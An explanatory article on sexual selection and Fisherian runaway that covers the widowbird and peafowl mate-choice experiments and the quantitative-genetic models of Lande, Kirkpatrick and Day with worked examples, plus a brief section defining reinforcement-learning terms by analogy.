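# Sexual selection, runaway display and costly traits in animals and learning agents

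## Ornaments, mate choice and the idea of an arms race

Sexual selection is the part of evolution that comes from differences in mating success. An animal that attracts more mates or drives off more rivals can leave more offspring than one that lives just as long. Charles Darwin proposed the idea in the nineteenth century to explain antlers, bright plumage, song and other traits that seem to do nothing for survival and often hinder it. Such traits raise the general question of when competition makes competitors stronger or cleverer in ways that help them elsewhere, and when it leads them to put ever more resources into something that counts only within the contest. Most of the evidence comes from animals, but the question also applies to computer programs that learn by satisfying a scorer or beating an opponent.

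An ornament is a trait that raises mating success and has no evident use for survival. A preference is a tendency to favour mates with more of a trait, or with a given amount of it. The chooser is the individual that selects a mate, and the displayer is the individual it accepts or rejects. Choosers are usually female and displayers usually male, but in phalaropes, a group of wading birds, the brighter females compete for plain males that sit on the eggs (Paul Ehrlich, David Dobkin and Darryl Wheye, *Sexual Selection*, Stanford University, 1988).

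### Darwin's two answers and Wallace's objection

The peacock was Darwin's hardest case. The bird is a little over a metre long from head to tail and more than two metres with its train, which has some 250 long feathers, about 150 of them tipped with an eyespot. Gadagkar (2003), in *Is the peacock merely beautiful or also honest?*, recounts Darwin's reasoning that natural selection should remove a trait that wastes resources and makes its bearer easier to catch. The trait can still persist if the male gains more in matings than he loses in survival. Researchers dispute how much the train actually harms a peacock.

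Darwin saw two ways for sexual selection to work. Males may fight or threaten one another for access to females, which would favour antlers and horns, or females may prefer some males to others, which would favour the traits they like. Darwin's contemporaries readily accepted rivalry between males. But Darwin thought the peacock looked "more like a dandy than a warrior", and he concluded that its train must have evolved through female choice.

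Darwin credited females with a "taste for the beautiful" to explain why a peahen should care about a male's ornaments. He did not try to explain the taste itself, comparing it to the way certain flavours are simply agreeable. Davis and Arnocky (2022), in *Darwin Versus Wallace*, describe how Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, at first agreed with him but turned against the idea from about 1876. Wallace accepted that females might well enjoy a display, but saw "no proof whatever that slight differences in that display" swayed their choice. He also did not believe that animals had an aesthetic sense. He held that bright colours were signs of vigour, helped animals to recognise their own species, or intimidated predators, and that the dull colours of many females protected them from predators.

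This debate mixes two disagreements. One is whether females choose mates by their ornaments at all, which an experiment can settle. The other is whether an ornament has to indicate its bearer's health or vigour for females to come to prefer it. Someone who accepts that females choose can still take either side on this second question, which Davis and Arnocky find is still open. They also find that evolutionary psychologists mostly side with Wallace by default.

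### The widowbird experiment

No one ran a good field test of the first question for more than a century. Male long-tailed widowbirds hold territories in African grassland, and females nest in the tall grass inside them. The female is streaked and inconspicuous, while the breeding male is black with red shoulders and has a tail about half a metre long. Andersson (1982) changed the length of males' tails in the Kenyan highlands and then counted nests (*Female choice selects for extreme tail length in a widowbird*).

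The essay by Ehrlich, Dobkin and Wheye describes the experiment's design. Andersson caught nine matched groups of four territorial males and randomly assigned the birds in each group to four treatments. He cut one male's tail about six inches from the base and glued the removed feathers to a second male's tail, making it some ten inches longer. He cut a third male's feathers and glued them back at their old length, and gave the fourth only leg rings. He also glued a small piece of each feather back onto the shortened birds so that they went through the same handling as the others. In *Revisiting Andersson 1982*, an interview with Sridhar (2017), Andersson recalls that he first planned to use only the ringed birds as controls, but added the cut-and-glued birds because he worried that the operation itself might have an effect. Fast-setting superglue, which was just coming on the market, made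 it possible to do the work in the field.

Before the treatment, the groups did not differ significantly in mating success, which Andersson measured as the number of nests with eggs or young in each territory. Afterwards, the males with lengthened tails gained the most new nests. *Figure 15.9 Sexual Selection in Action*, a Macmillan Learning textbook companion page, reports that these males had about twice the success of the two control groups, and males with shortened tails about half. Andersson's abstract reports only that males with lengthened tails did better than those with normal or reduced tails, not that normal tails did better than reduced ones. The better-supported result is also the more surprising one, because it means that females favoured tails much longer than these males had grown.

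Andersson found that males with shortened tails held their territories as long as the other males, and that the numbers of display flights and territorial encounters did not change significantly after handling. These results make it unlikely, though still possible, that long tails worked by impressing rival males, as later peacock researchers also noted. Andersson described other limits of the study in an interview with Sridhar. DNA paternity tests did not yet exist, so he used nests in a male's territory as a proxy for offspring, though the male may not have fathered them. The experiment was also too brief to show why females prefer long tails. By the time of the interview, nobody had studied mate choice in this species again, although experiments on other long-tailed birds have often found the same kind of preference.

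### Do peahens choose by the train?

Andersson had first wanted to do the experiment on peacocks, and went to Sri Lanka in 1979 to look into it. The display grounds there were in jungle with elephants and wild buffalo. Later studies of peafowl mostly used feral birds in parks, and the results are much less clear.

Marion Petrie and colleagues began watching a free-ranging population of peafowl at Whipsnade Park in England in 1987. Peacocks gather on leks, which are display grounds where females inspect the males and receive only sperm from them. By Gadagkar's account, the team saw 33 copulations on a lek of ten males, 12 of them by a single bird, and the number of eyespots accounted for over half of the variation in mating success. The team followed eleven females from arrival to mating. In ten cases, the female mated with the male that had the most eyespots of those she had visited.

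This correlation may arise because peahens respond to some other trait, such as strength, that goes with eyespots. Petrie and Halliday (1994), in *Experimental and natural changes in the peacock's (Pavo cristatus) train can affect mating success*, therefore cut the 20 outermost eyespots from some males over the winter and compared each bird's matings before and after. The six clipped males averaged 2.5 fewer copulations afterwards, while 15 comparison males averaged 0.4 more. The difference was significant in a one-tailed test (P = 0.035), but this is weak support because a two-tailed test would give about 0.07. A bigger problem is that only three of the comparison males had been captured and handled, and those three averaged two fewer copulations, nearly as large a drop as in the clipped birds. Petrie and Halliday argued that capture probably did not cause the decline, but conceded that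 they could not rule it out. Another of Petrie's experiments, which Susan Milius described in *Science News*, gives some support to the eyespot explanation, because fastening the cut eyespots back into the train restored the males' success.

Takahashi, Arita and colleagues (2008) contradicted the earlier findings in *Peahens do not prefer peacocks with more elaborate trains*. They watched a feral population in Japan for seven years and found no preference for more eyespots, a more symmetrical arrangement or a longer train. They also found that some of the male behaviour correlated with mating success was a response to what females were doing, so the correlation was weak evidence of female choice. According to Rob Simmons's summary of the exchange, Petrie and others replied that the density of eyespots might matter more than their number, and that the Japanese team may have relied on too few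 males. Roslyn Dakin, who had repeated the clipping experiment in North America, was not persuaded by the objection about sample size. In a 2011 essay on a Carleton University page, she wrote that the Japanese flock of 70 to 100 birds was about as large as the flocks in earlier studies, and that the team had recorded a couple of hundred copulations with consistent methods.

Dakin's own data suggested how both sides could be right. Dakin and Montgomerie (2011), in *Peahens prefer peacocks displaying more eyespots, but rarely*, confirmed that removing 20 or more eyespots lowers a male's success. But nearly all adult males grow about 165 to 170 eyespots, and most of the differences between them come from broken or lost feathers. Clipping 20 produces a train outside the range that females normally see. Peahens seem to reject the few males with badly depleted trains and choose among the others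 by something else. This is the best account of the conflict so far. Such a threshold would stop trains from shrinking without pushing them to grow, whereas the widowbird result points to a preference that could still favor longer tails.

Researchers have not settled what the "something else" might be. Dakin and Montgomerie (2013), in *Eye for an eyespot*, examined the colours of the eyespots, which they measured with a model of peafowl vision. Jessica Yorzinski put eye-trackers on peahens and, as Live Science's *Not Impressed* reports, saw them glance back and forth across the lower part of the train, perhaps to judge its width. Null results are not limited to peacocks. *A lot of variation and asymmetry in the white patches of male capercaillie tails* (2026) found no link between those patches and mate choice in a large grouse, and lists several earlier studies in which the males with the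 most extreme ornaments had no advantage.

### Fitness, inheritance and the Price equation

Fitness is an individual's expected contribution of offspring to later generations, and viability is the survival part of fitness, apart from mating success. An ornament can lower viability and still raise fitness. Suppose a plain male has an 80 per cent chance of reaching the breeding season and has two offspring if he does, while an ornamented male has a 50 per cent chance and has four. The plain male's expected number of offspring is 1.6 and the ornamented male's is 2, so the ornament will spread if sons inherit it.

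How far offspring inherit an ornament depends on additive genetic variance, the part of the variation in a trait that parents pass on predictably. Heritability is that part divided by the total variation. If all the differences in eyespot number between peacocks came from snagged feathers, heritability would be zero, and no amount of choosing by peahens would change the next generation's trains.

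The American theorist George Price published a general statement of the bookkeeping in 1970. Write z for an individual's trait, w for its number of offspring, and a bar for an average. The change in the average trait from one generation to the next is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

The first term is selection, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait have more offspring. The second is transmission, where Δz is the difference between a parent's trait and the average among its offspring, and E means the average over all parents. The equation is an identity that holds for any population, so it doesn't explain why males with longer tails have more offspring. The cause might be female choice, rivalry between males, or a good territory that both feeds the male and attracts females. Andersson separated the effect of the tail from that of the territory by changing the length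 of males' tails with scissors and glue.

Suppose four males have tails of 10, 12, 14 and 16 units and father 1, 1, 2 and 4 offspring. Their average tail is 13 units. Counting each father once per offspring raises the average to (10 + 12 + 28 + 64) / 8 = 14.25. The difference, 1.25, is the selection differential. It equals the first term of the equation, which is the covariance between tail length and offspring number (2.5) divided by the average number of offspring (2). If heritability is 0.4, only 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.5 of this difference is heritable. Selection has acted only on fathers, and mothers supply half of the genes, so the sons' average tail rises by half of that, 0.25, to 13.25. The transmission term is therefore 0.25 − 1.25 = −1.

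The evolution of ornaments also depends strongly on genetic covariance, written B, which is the degree to which genes for a stronger preference and genes for a larger ornament occur in the same individuals. Males carry genes for preference without using them, and females carry genes for tails, so when B is positive, selection on tails also shifts the preference. The four tails above have a variance of 5, so selection amounts to 1.25 / 5 = 0.25 per unit of tail. If B were 0.8, the average preference would rise by 0.8 × 0.25 / 2 = 0.1 in the same generation, although no female had gained anything by being choosy. The statistician Ronald Fisher saw that this process could reinforce itself.

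### Kinds of escalation, and kinds of uselessness

The term "arms race" covers several different processes. When males compete with each other, a stag's antlers matter only relative to those of other stags. If every male grows antlers a tenth larger, the ranking stays the same, but they all have to grow and carry more bone. A race between displayer and chooser requires a conflict of interest. A male gains by being accepted even when he is a poor mate, so selection favours displays that overcome the female's judgement, and then favours females who are harder to persuade. Davis and Arnocky describe one way such a race can begin, the sensory trap, in which a courting male imitates a stimulus that females already respond to for an unrelated reason.

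When a preference and an ornament grow together because the same individuals inherit both, the process is hardly a race, since neither side needs to lose. It can look just like a conflict between displayer and chooser, with bigger displays and more demanding females in each generation, but the females change for a different reason. In a conflict, choosy females leave more offspring because they avoid bad matings, whereas in the joint process their preference can spread simply because it is inherited with the genes for the ornament.

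"Useless" can also mean several things. An ornament may harm survival, carry no information about its bearer's quality, or have no use outside the contest for mates. A trait that is favoured only because choosers prefer it is called arbitrary. An ornament can be useless in one of these senses but not another. A tail that only well-fed males can grow may be both dangerous and informative, while a patch of colour may be harmless and uninformative. Large antlers can be a fair guide to a stag's strength and still have little use except in fighting other stags.

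The peacock literature shows why the information an ornament carries should be considered separately from the harm it does. Gadagkar, relying on the Whipsnade studies, calls the train an honest indicator of male quality, while Takahashi and colleagues conclude that it does not reliably reflect a male's condition. The University of Maryland's *Peahens do not Prefer Peacocks with more Elaborate Trains* reports that, in the same Japanese study, males killed by predators had longer trains than the survivors. This finding concerns harm and does not settle whether a peahen can judge a male by the length of his train.

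### Terms for learning agents

A learning agent is a computer program that changes its behaviour with experience. Its policy is the rule by which it turns inputs into actions or text. A reward is a number that scores what the agent did, and reinforcement learning is a family of training methods that adjust the policy to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The judge is whatever scores the agent's outputs: people, a reward model (a second program trained to predict people's ratings) or another language model (a program that produces text). A judge resembles a chooser in some ways, but a policy and its judge do not inherit genes from common parents, so nothing corresponds to B unless the training procedure links them. In self-play, the agent trains against copies or past versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does.

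## How preference and ornament can drive each other upward

Darwin left the peahen's taste unexplained, and Wallace doubted that it mattered. Fisher took up the problem in a 1915 paper and, at more length, in a 1930 book. He treated preference as an inherited trait that could itself evolve. A taste will spread if hens that have it leave more descendants than hens with other tastes, whether or not the birds have any sense of beauty.

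### Fisher's argument

Suppose that male birds with slightly longer tails fly a little better, an advantage unrelated to mating. A female that prefers longer tails will tend to have longer-tailed sons, which survive slightly better than other females' sons, so her preference spreads along with the tails. Once the preference is common, a long tail also brings extra mates, and this second advantage grows as the preference grows.

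Tails may then grow past the best length for flight, because a male that flies worse can still leave more offspring if enough hens want him. As long as long-tailed males leave more offspring overall, the hens with the strongest preference have the most successful sons, and their daughters inherit the preference, so tails and preferences increase together. Fisher reasoned that the speed of change would be proportional to the development already reached, so growth would be exponential until the males' losses in survival offset their gains in matings.

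Biologists often call this the "sexy son" idea, because the choosy hen gains through her attractive sons. Mead and Arnold (2004), in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection*, point out that the phrase originally had a narrower meaning: a female picks an attractive male even though she raises fewer young by doing so. Suppose she raises four young with him but could have raised five with a plain male. If half of any brood are sons and ordinary offspring have two young each, the plain male would give her ten grandchildren. The attractive male gives her the same number if each of his sons has three young, and more if they have more than three. Fisher's argument holds without this sacrifice, even if every female raises the same number of young whatever mate she picks.

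*A Guide to Sexual Selection Theory* (Kuijper, Pen and Weissing, 2012) recounts that many biologists were sceptical of Fisher's argument for decades. He had drawn a surprising conclusion from an indirect process, mostly in words, and it was hard to tell whether his conclusion followed. Russell Lande and Mark Kirkpatrick supplied the mathematics in 1981 and 1982.

### Why mate choice links the genes

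The preference can rise along with the tails because mate choice brings together the genes for both. Some genes affect how feathers grow and others affect how a bird sees and judges them, and the two sets may lie on different chromosomes. But a female with a strong preference tends to mate with a long-tailed male, so their sons and daughters tend to inherit both preference genes from her and tail genes from him.

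A small calculation shows roughly how strongly mate choice can link a preference to an ornament in one generation. Suppose animals carry one copy of each gene, inherited at random from either parent. Half have a gene for an ornament, which carries no disadvantage here, and half have a gene for preferring it, with no association between the two. A female with the preference gene is three times as likely to accept an ornamented male as a plain one, so 75 per cent of her matings are with ornamented males, against 50 per cent for other females. Among the offspring, about 53 per cent of those with the ornament gene also have the preference gene, compared with 46 per cent of those without it.

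The preference gene is still no more common than before. But ornamented sons are now more likely to carry it, and they get more than their share of matings in the next round. The preference gene therefore spreads along with the ornament gene, but more slowly. Over the two generations, its frequency rises from 50 to about 50.4 per cent, while the ornament gene's rises from 50 to 62 per cent.

Veller, Muralidhar and Haig (2020), in *On the logic of Fisherian sexual selection*, compare the preference gene to a "greenbeard" gene, an imaginary gene that gives its bearers green beards and makes them help anyone else who has one. Such a gene spreads because the help goes to copies of itself. Similarly, a preference gene leads females to mate with ornamented males, who are more likely than other males to carry the preference gene.

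Most animals have two sets of chromosomes, one from each parent, so the ornament and preference genes can be associated across the two sets or within one. An ornamented male may have the ornament gene in the set from his father and the preference gene in the set from his mother. When he makes sperm, the two can end up in the same set, and his offspring can then inherit them together. Veller and colleagues simulated a population in which they broke up the within-set associations every generation, and the preference still spread, though more slowly. When the two genes reassort freely, both kinds of association contribute equally, so Fisher's process doesn't require the genes to be neighbours on a chromosome.

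### Kirkpatrick's two-gene model

Kirkpatrick's model uses the same simplified animals, with one copy of each gene, and adds a cost. For every plain male that survives to breed, only 1 − s ornamented males do. Write t for the frequency of the ornament gene, p for the frequency of the preference gene, and D for the covariance between them, which plays the part of B in this model. The changes per generation, as Kuijper and colleagues present them, are

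Δt = ½ t(1 − t)A

Δp = ½ DA

Here A is the net advantage of the ornament, combining the extra matings and lower survival of males that have it. The preference changes only through D, so if D were zero, p would stay the same however well the ornamented males did.

The ornament stops changing when A is zero. If a choosy female favours ornamented males by a factor of a, the supplement to Kuijper and colleagues gives this balance as

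p = s[1 + t(a(1 − s) − 1)] / [(1 − s)(a − 1)]

The balance points form a straight line. If the ornament reduces survival by 20 per cent and choosy females have a threefold preference for it, the line is p = 0.125(1 + 1.4t), where p is the share of females that are choosy and t is the share of young males that are ornamented. A rare ornament will disappear if fewer than about an eighth of females are choosy, and it will spread to every male if more than 30 per cent are. Between these values, ornamented and plain males can coexist. For instance, when half of the young males are ornamented, the extra matings exactly offset the extra deaths if about 21 per cent of females are choosy.

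A costly ornament spreads only if the preference for it is already fairly common. In Fisher's account, the initial advantage makes the preference common enough. Veller and colleagues ran a version of the model with two copies of each gene and the ornament gene starting at 5 per cent. The ornament spread when the preference gene began at 25 per cent and died out when it began at 15 per cent.

In the same simulations, the preference stopped rising soon after every male had the ornament, because females no longer had anything to choose between. Mutation can keep some plain males in the population and let the preference go on spreading for thousands of generations. But a single gene that is either present or absent cannot give males longer and longer tails. Mead and Arnold therefore say that two-gene models cannot produce a runaway, and Lande's model was needed to test Fisher's best-known claim.

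### Lande's model

Lande treated the ornament and the preference as continuous traits, each affected by many genes. Only males express the ornament and only females express the preference. Males provide only sperm and can mate repeatedly, and every female mates and raises the same number of young whichever male she chooses. Let z be the average ornament size in the population and y the average preference, meaning the ornament size that females like best, with both in the same units, such as centimetres of tail.

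Survival is highest for males with a tail of length θ and falls off in a bell-shaped curve on either side. The width of this curve is ω, so a large ω means that departures from the best length do little harm. Each female's willingness to mate falls off in a similar curve around her favourite length, with width ν. If both curves are wide compared with the variation among males, which is what weak selection means here, the total force of selection on tails is approximately

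β = (θ − z)/ω² + (y − z)/ν²

The first term is the pull of survival toward θ and the second is the pull of mate choice toward y. This β measures selection per unit of tail, like the 0.25 in the earlier example of four males. The averages then change in each generation by

Δz = ½Gβ

Δy = ½Bβ

where G is the additive genetic variance of the ornament and B is its genetic covariance with the preference. Each formula has a half because selection acts on tails only in fathers. In the earlier example G was 2 and B was 0.8, which gives the same increases of 0.25 in tails and 0.1 in preference.

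Selection does not act on the preference itself in this model. A female who insists on long tails has no more young than one who mates with the first male she meets, and the preference, y, changes only because B links it to the ornament. If choosing lowered her fitness even slightly, the model's results would change a great deal. Fisher's remark that choosy hens have more successful sons is still true while tails are lengthening, but in the model that success appears in the next generation, as selection on the sons' tails.

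#### The line of equilibria

Evolution stops when β is zero. Let α = ν²/ω², the ratio of the squared width of the preference curve to that of the survival curve. A small α means that females are choosy and survival is forgiving. Multiplying β = 0 through by ν² gives

α(θ − z) + (y − z) = 0

and therefore

y = (1 + α)z − αθ

Any combination of z and y on this line is an equilibrium. At one of these points, females prefer θ, the tail that is best for survival. At every other point, mate choice pulls tails away from θ exactly as hard as survival pulls them back. Lande and Arnold (1985), in *Evolution of Mating Preference and Sexual Dimorphism*, explain that there are infinitely many equilibria because no selection acts on the preference. For any average tail, some average preference would hold it in place.

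Long-tailed males have no overall advantage once a population is on the line. Their extra matings only make up for their extra deaths, so the sons of choosy females are no longer more successful than the sons of other females.

#### When the line is stable

The ratio B/G determines whether a population moves toward the line or away from it. Mead and Arnold picture many males breeding, with the average preference of each male's daughters plotted against the average tail length of his sons. B/G is the slope of the line through those points. If it is 0.5, fathers whose sons have tails one centimetre longer have daughters who prefer tails half a centimetre longer. Since Δy/Δz = B/G, a population under selection also moves along a path with this slope.

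Now let d be how far the average preference lies above the line of equilibria:

d = y − (1 + α)z + αθ

The force of selection is simply β = d/ν². In one generation, d changes by Δy − (1 + α)Δz, which equals

Δd = (G / 2ν²) × (B/G − (1 + α)) × d

If B/G is less than 1 + α, the bracket is negative and d shrinks. Tail length catches up with the preference faster than the preference moves ahead, so the population's evolution slows and it settles on the line. If B/G is greater than 1 + α, each increase in tail length raises the preference by more than is needed to sustain the longer tails. The gap then grows by a fixed percentage each generation, so selection gets stronger and both traits accelerate, producing the exponential growth that Fisher predicted.

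Ornament and preference increase together in both cases, but Mead and Arnold use "runaway" only for the accelerating case and call the other "walk-towards". They think walking toward the line may be more common in nature because it requires less extreme genetic values.

### A worked example

Let tail length be measured from the best length for survival, so that θ = 0, and let α = 0.5. The line of equilibria is then y = 1.5z. Suppose males start at the survival optimum, z = 0, but females on average prefer tails three units longer, y = 3.

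If B/G = 0.5, the population moves along the path y = 3 + 0.5z until it meets the line at z = 3 and y = 4.5. It stays there, with the males' tails three units away from the tail that is best for survival.

With B/G = 2, the path is y = 3 + 2z. As tails grow, the preference moves further above the line. The path crosses the line at z = −6, but the population is moving away from that point.

Suppose the variance in tail length among males is 1, with G = 0.4, ν² = 20 and ω² = 40. In the stable case, the gap closes by 1 per cent per generation, so the population covers half the distance to its resting point in about 69 generations. A male with the final average tail is about 11 per cent less likely to survive than a male at the optimum. In the runaway case, the gap widens by 0.5 per cent per generation and doubles about every 139 generations. Tails grow by 6 units in the first doubling period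 and by 12 in the second. By then a typical male's chance of surviving is below 2 per cent of that of a male at the optimum, and nothing in Lande's equations stops the process.

The covariance also makes tails longer when there is no runaway. If B were zero, the preference would stay at 3 and tails would still grow to z = 2, because females already prefer long tails. A ratio of 0.5 takes tails to z = 3, and a ratio of 1.2, still below the runaway threshold of 1.5, takes them to z = 10. A very exaggerated ornament is therefore not enough to show that a runaway has happened.

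#### The preference variance a runaway needs

Write H for the additive genetic variance of the preference. The genetic correlation between ornament and preference is r = B/√(GH), and it has to be less than 1. Rearranging gives H = (B/G)² × G/r², so B/G = 2 is possible only if H is more than four times G. Lower correlations require much more variation among females:

| B/G | Where the example population settles | H must exceed | H if r = 0.5 | H if r = 0.2 |
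|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | z = 3, y = 4.5 | 0.25G | 1G | 6.25G |
| 1.2 | z = 10, y = 15 | 1.44G | 5.76G | 36G |
| 2 | never settles | 4G | 16G | 100G |

The last two columns are the realistic ones. Roff and Fairbairn (2014), in *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating*, cite an earlier theoretical estimate by Kirkpatrick and Barton that puts the upper limit of the correlation at 0.5. They then simulated populations of 10,000 animals with 100 genes for each trait, and let the correlation arise from mate choice alone. It depended heavily on how many males a female could inspect. In simulations without survival selection on the males, the correlation was at most 0.2 when she could inspect up to five males and at most 0.4 with up to 20, but could come close to 1 with 100. In the field studies they surveyed, females inspected fewer than five males on average,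 and most of the correlations in their simulations were below 0.2.

At r = 0.2, the genetic standard deviation of females' preferred tail length would have to be ten times that of males' actual tail length. If the males' standard deviation were 2 centimetres, the females' would have to be 20. Hall, Kirkpatrick and West (2000), in *Runaway sexual selection when female preferences are directly selected*, also find that a runaway with this kind of preference needs very large differences between females.

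#### Other kinds of preference

The example assumes that each female has a fixed favourite length, which Lande called an absolute preference. A female might instead have a relative preference, favouring males whose tails are longer than the current average. Her target then moves up whenever tails get longer, so males never catch up with it. In Lande and Arnold's equations, this lowers the threshold for a runaway from 1 + α to α, or from 1.5 to 0.5 in the example. With very choosy females and α = 0.05, a correlation of 0.2 would be enough for a runaway even if H were only about a fifteenth of G.

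Lande's third kind of preference is open-ended: a female always prefers a longer tail, however long it already is. Hall and colleagues find this kind especially prone to runaway, so the plausibility of a runaway depends heavily on how females compare males. In the widowbird experiment, females favoured tails longer than any these males had grown, which rules out a fixed preferred length near the normal one. But an open-ended preference, a relative preference and a fixed preferred length far above the normal range could all produce that result.

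Roff and Fairbairn also used their simulations to check Lande's stability condition. It correctly predicted when runaways would occur, except when preferences were relative and survival selection also acted on the males. In those cases, which in theory most favour a runaway, it could predict too many runaways or too few, depending on how many males each female sampled.

Lande held the strength of preference, ν, constant and let only the preferred tail length evolve. Xu, Lerch and Servedio (2023), in *The Fisher process of sexual selection with the coevolution of preference strength*, let the strength evolve too. In a model with separate genes for ornament and preference strength, stronger preferences kept spreading as long as mutation maintained plain males, but selection for them was so weak that genetic drift would probably outweigh it in populations of moderate size. In a model closer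 to Lande's, where males with intermediate tails survived best, preferences generally did not strengthen without limit. They could do so if survival always favoured smaller ornaments and females were choosy enough at the start. If females began less choosy, they could instead evolve toward mating at random.

### Two senses in which the result is arbitrary

#### The resting point depends on history and chance

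In Lande's model, a species' final tail length depends on where the population starts. If the example population had started with y = 1 instead of 3, it would have settled at z = 1 and y = 1.5. If its females had preferred tails three units shorter than the survival optimum, it would have settled at z = −3 and y = −4.5, so the same process can also make a trait smaller than survival alone would favour. CSHL Press' *Evolution of Female Preferences*, a textbook companion page, attributes the final position on a stable line to the females' arbitrary sensory biases.

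A population also does not stay at one point on the line forever. In a finite population, some animals leave more offspring than others by luck, and average traits wander from one generation to the next. This is genetic drift. Selection pushes a population back if it drifts off a stable line, but nothing resists movement along the line. Uyeda, Arnold and colleagues (2009), in *Drift promotes speciation by sexual selection*, give Lande's approximation for how far separate populations that began at the same point will spread apart. After T generations, the variance of their average ornaments is

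H(1 − r²)T / [Nₑ(1 + α − B/G)²]

Nₑ is the effective population size, roughly the number of breeding animals that counts for drift. In the stable example, with H = G = 0.4, r = 0.5 and Nₑ = 1,000, the average tails of different populations have a standard deviation of about 0.55 after 1,000 generations and about 1.7 after 10,000, compared with 1 among the males within a population. The formula implies that the spread becomes very large as B/G approaches 1 + α, because selection then returns populations to the line slowly and at points far from where they left it.

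Uyeda and colleagues simulated pairs of populations that started at the same survival optimum and calculated how readily members of one would mate with members of the other. Drift could separate them into effectively different species within about a thousand generations, even with effective population sizes of 1,000 or more. However, they assumed genetic correlations between 0.6 and 0.9, much higher than most of those that arose in Roff and Fairbairn's simulations. With equal genetic variances and their lowest value of α, 0.05, reducing the correlation from 0.9 to 0.2 cuts the variance in Lande's formula to about a sixth. In the model, populations still drift apart, but how fast they do so is much less certain.

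#### The ornament need not carry information

Ornaments produced by Fisher's process can also be arbitrary in that they do not have to indicate any inherent quality in their bearers, as Kuijper and colleagues conclude. Lande's equations do not include a male's health, strength or other genes. A long tail matters in them only because it affects his survival and because females prefer it. Fisher's account begins with a tail that helps its owner, but the tail can keep growing after it stops helping.

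This model offers a third position in the dispute between Darwin and Wallace. Females can evolve a preference for something that tells them nothing about a male's vigour, and we can explain this without assuming they have an aesthetic sense. But the model also allows the ornament to be informative. Mead and Arnold note that the "ornament" in these equations could be body size, vigour or another sign of a male's ability to survive, and that a runaway is possible in models where females also gain good genes for their offspring. Testing whether an ornament reflects a male's health therefore can't settle whether Fisher's process produced it. The process remains possible if the ornament does reflect health, and other explanations, such as a sensory trap, remain possible if it doesn't.

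## What stops, reverses or restarts a runaway

Lande's line of equilibria depends on the assumption that choosing a mate does not reduce a female's fitness. But a female spends time and energy comparing males, and may meet a predator while doing it. Day (2000), in *Sexual Selection and the Evolution of Costly Female Preferences*, shows why even a tiny reduction in fitness changes the outcome.

### Why a small cost matters

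Preference is open-ended in this model. Let y now stand for its strength, so that females with y = 0 mate at random, while positive values favour longer tails than average and negative values shorter ones. The averages change by

Δz = Gβ + Bγ

Δy = Bβ + Hγ

where β is selection on tails and γ is selection on the preference itself, which Lande left out. They are

β = ½ay − c(z − θ)

γ = −by

Here a is the effect of preference on males' mating success, c is how quickly survival falls as tails depart from θ, and b sets how much fitness a female loses by choosing. A female with preference y loses a fraction by² of her fitness.

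If b is zero, evolution stops wherever β is zero, which is anywhere on the line y = 2c(z − θ)/a. If b is above zero, however small, evolution stops only where γ is also zero. This requires y = 0, and β is then zero only at z = θ. That leaves a single equilibrium, with no preference and no exaggeration.

Once the population is on the line, a choosy female's sons do no better than other females' sons. Nothing offsets what she loses by choosing, so the preference declines. Survival selection then shortens the tails, and the population moves down the line to θ.

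The size of the cost affects only how long this takes. In one of Day's examples, G and H are 1, B is 0.1, a is 0.1, c is 1/30 and b is 1/300. Suppose tails are 3 units longer than is best for survival and a preference of 2 keeps them that long. Choosing costs each female about 1.3 per cent of her fitness, and the exaggeration halves about every 175 generations. With a tenth of the cost, it halves about every 1,800 generations. A long tail could therefore persist for thousands of generations after the conditions that produced it have ended.

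A runaway can still happen when there is a cost, but in these equations the cost raises the threshold for B/G from 2c/a to 2c/a + 2bH/(aG), or from 0.67 to 0.73 with the same numbers. A runaway would then require a genetic correlation of 0.73, and most of the correlations in Roff and Fairbairn's simulations were below 0.2. With correlations that low, this population would end up at the point.

Henshaw, Fromhage and Jones (2022), in *The evolution of mating preferences for genetic attractiveness and quality*, simulated females that lose fecundity by inspecting more males, but not by having a preference. Arbitrary ornaments could persist without any further mechanism only when searching reduced fecundity very little. When ornaments reflected a male's quality, females kept searching even when the loss was about a hundred times greater. Because they were already searching, they could also exercise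 their other preferences without losing more fecundity, so arbitrary ornaments evolved alongside the informative ones.

### Mutation that shrinks ornaments

Andrew Pomiankowski, Yoh Iwasa and Sean Nee found another way out in 1991, which Day summarises. They assumed that mutation tends to make ornaments smaller, which is plausible because a random change is more likely to spoil an elaborate structure than to enlarge it. If mutation shortens the average tail by u in each generation, the first equation becomes

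Δz = Gβ + Bγ − u

Tails now stay the same length only if selection keeps lengthening them. Long-tailed males therefore have a small but permanent advantage, which choosy females' sons share. The covariance B raises the preference as fast as the cost lowers it, and the two balance at

y = uB / [b(GH − B²)]

With the earlier numbers and u at 0.01 genetic standard deviations per generation, the preference settles at 0.3 and tails are only 0.15 units longer than the survival optimum. If choosing lowers fitness by only a tenth as much, the preference settles at 3 and tails at 4.2 units. Biased mutation can therefore preserve a preference that lowers fitness, but it produces a large ornament only when the loss of fitness from choosing is small. If aB is less than 2bH, mutation leaves tails shorter than θ although females prefer long ones.

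### Repeated growth and decay

Iwasa and Pomiankowski produced endless change in a 1995 model by altering the cost to males. *Sexual Conflict and the Evolution of Female Preferences* (van Doorn and Weissing, 2006) describes male survival in this model as hardly changing near the best tail length and then falling steeply. This turns the line of equilibria into a curve that is almost flat near θ and steep further out. As with Lande's line, a population runs away from the curve wherever B/G exceeds the curve's slope.

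Suppose θ = 0, the curve is y = 0.01z³, and B/G = 0.12. The curve is then too flat to hold a population whose tails are within 2 units of the survival optimum. A population that starts near zero with a slight preference for long tails runs away until its tails are about 3.5 units too long. If choosing slightly lowers female fitness, the preference then slowly weakens, and tails shrink until they are 2 units too long. The population then leaves the curve again, and tails quickly shrink past the optimum until they are 4 units too short and females prefer short ones. This preference also lowers fitness, so it weakens too, and eventually tails quickly lengthen until they are 4 units too long.

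In 1998, Pomiankowski and Iwasa extended the model to several ornaments, with a separate preference for each. Mead and Arnold report that Fisher's process can exaggerate several ornaments together even when choice is costly, and that different surroundings can start populations on different cycles. They suggest that these cycles might explain the variety of ornaments in newts, jumping spiders and lekking birds. In a related model that includes genetic quality, one informative ornament can prevent others from evolving, so they doubt that all of a lekking bird's ornaments are informative.

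Van Doorn and Weissing found that conflict between the sexes can also keep ornaments and preferences changing indefinitely. Males of poor quality gain by displaying as much as good ones, while females gain by telling them apart. The continual change may help explain why many lineages have lost elaborate ornaments.

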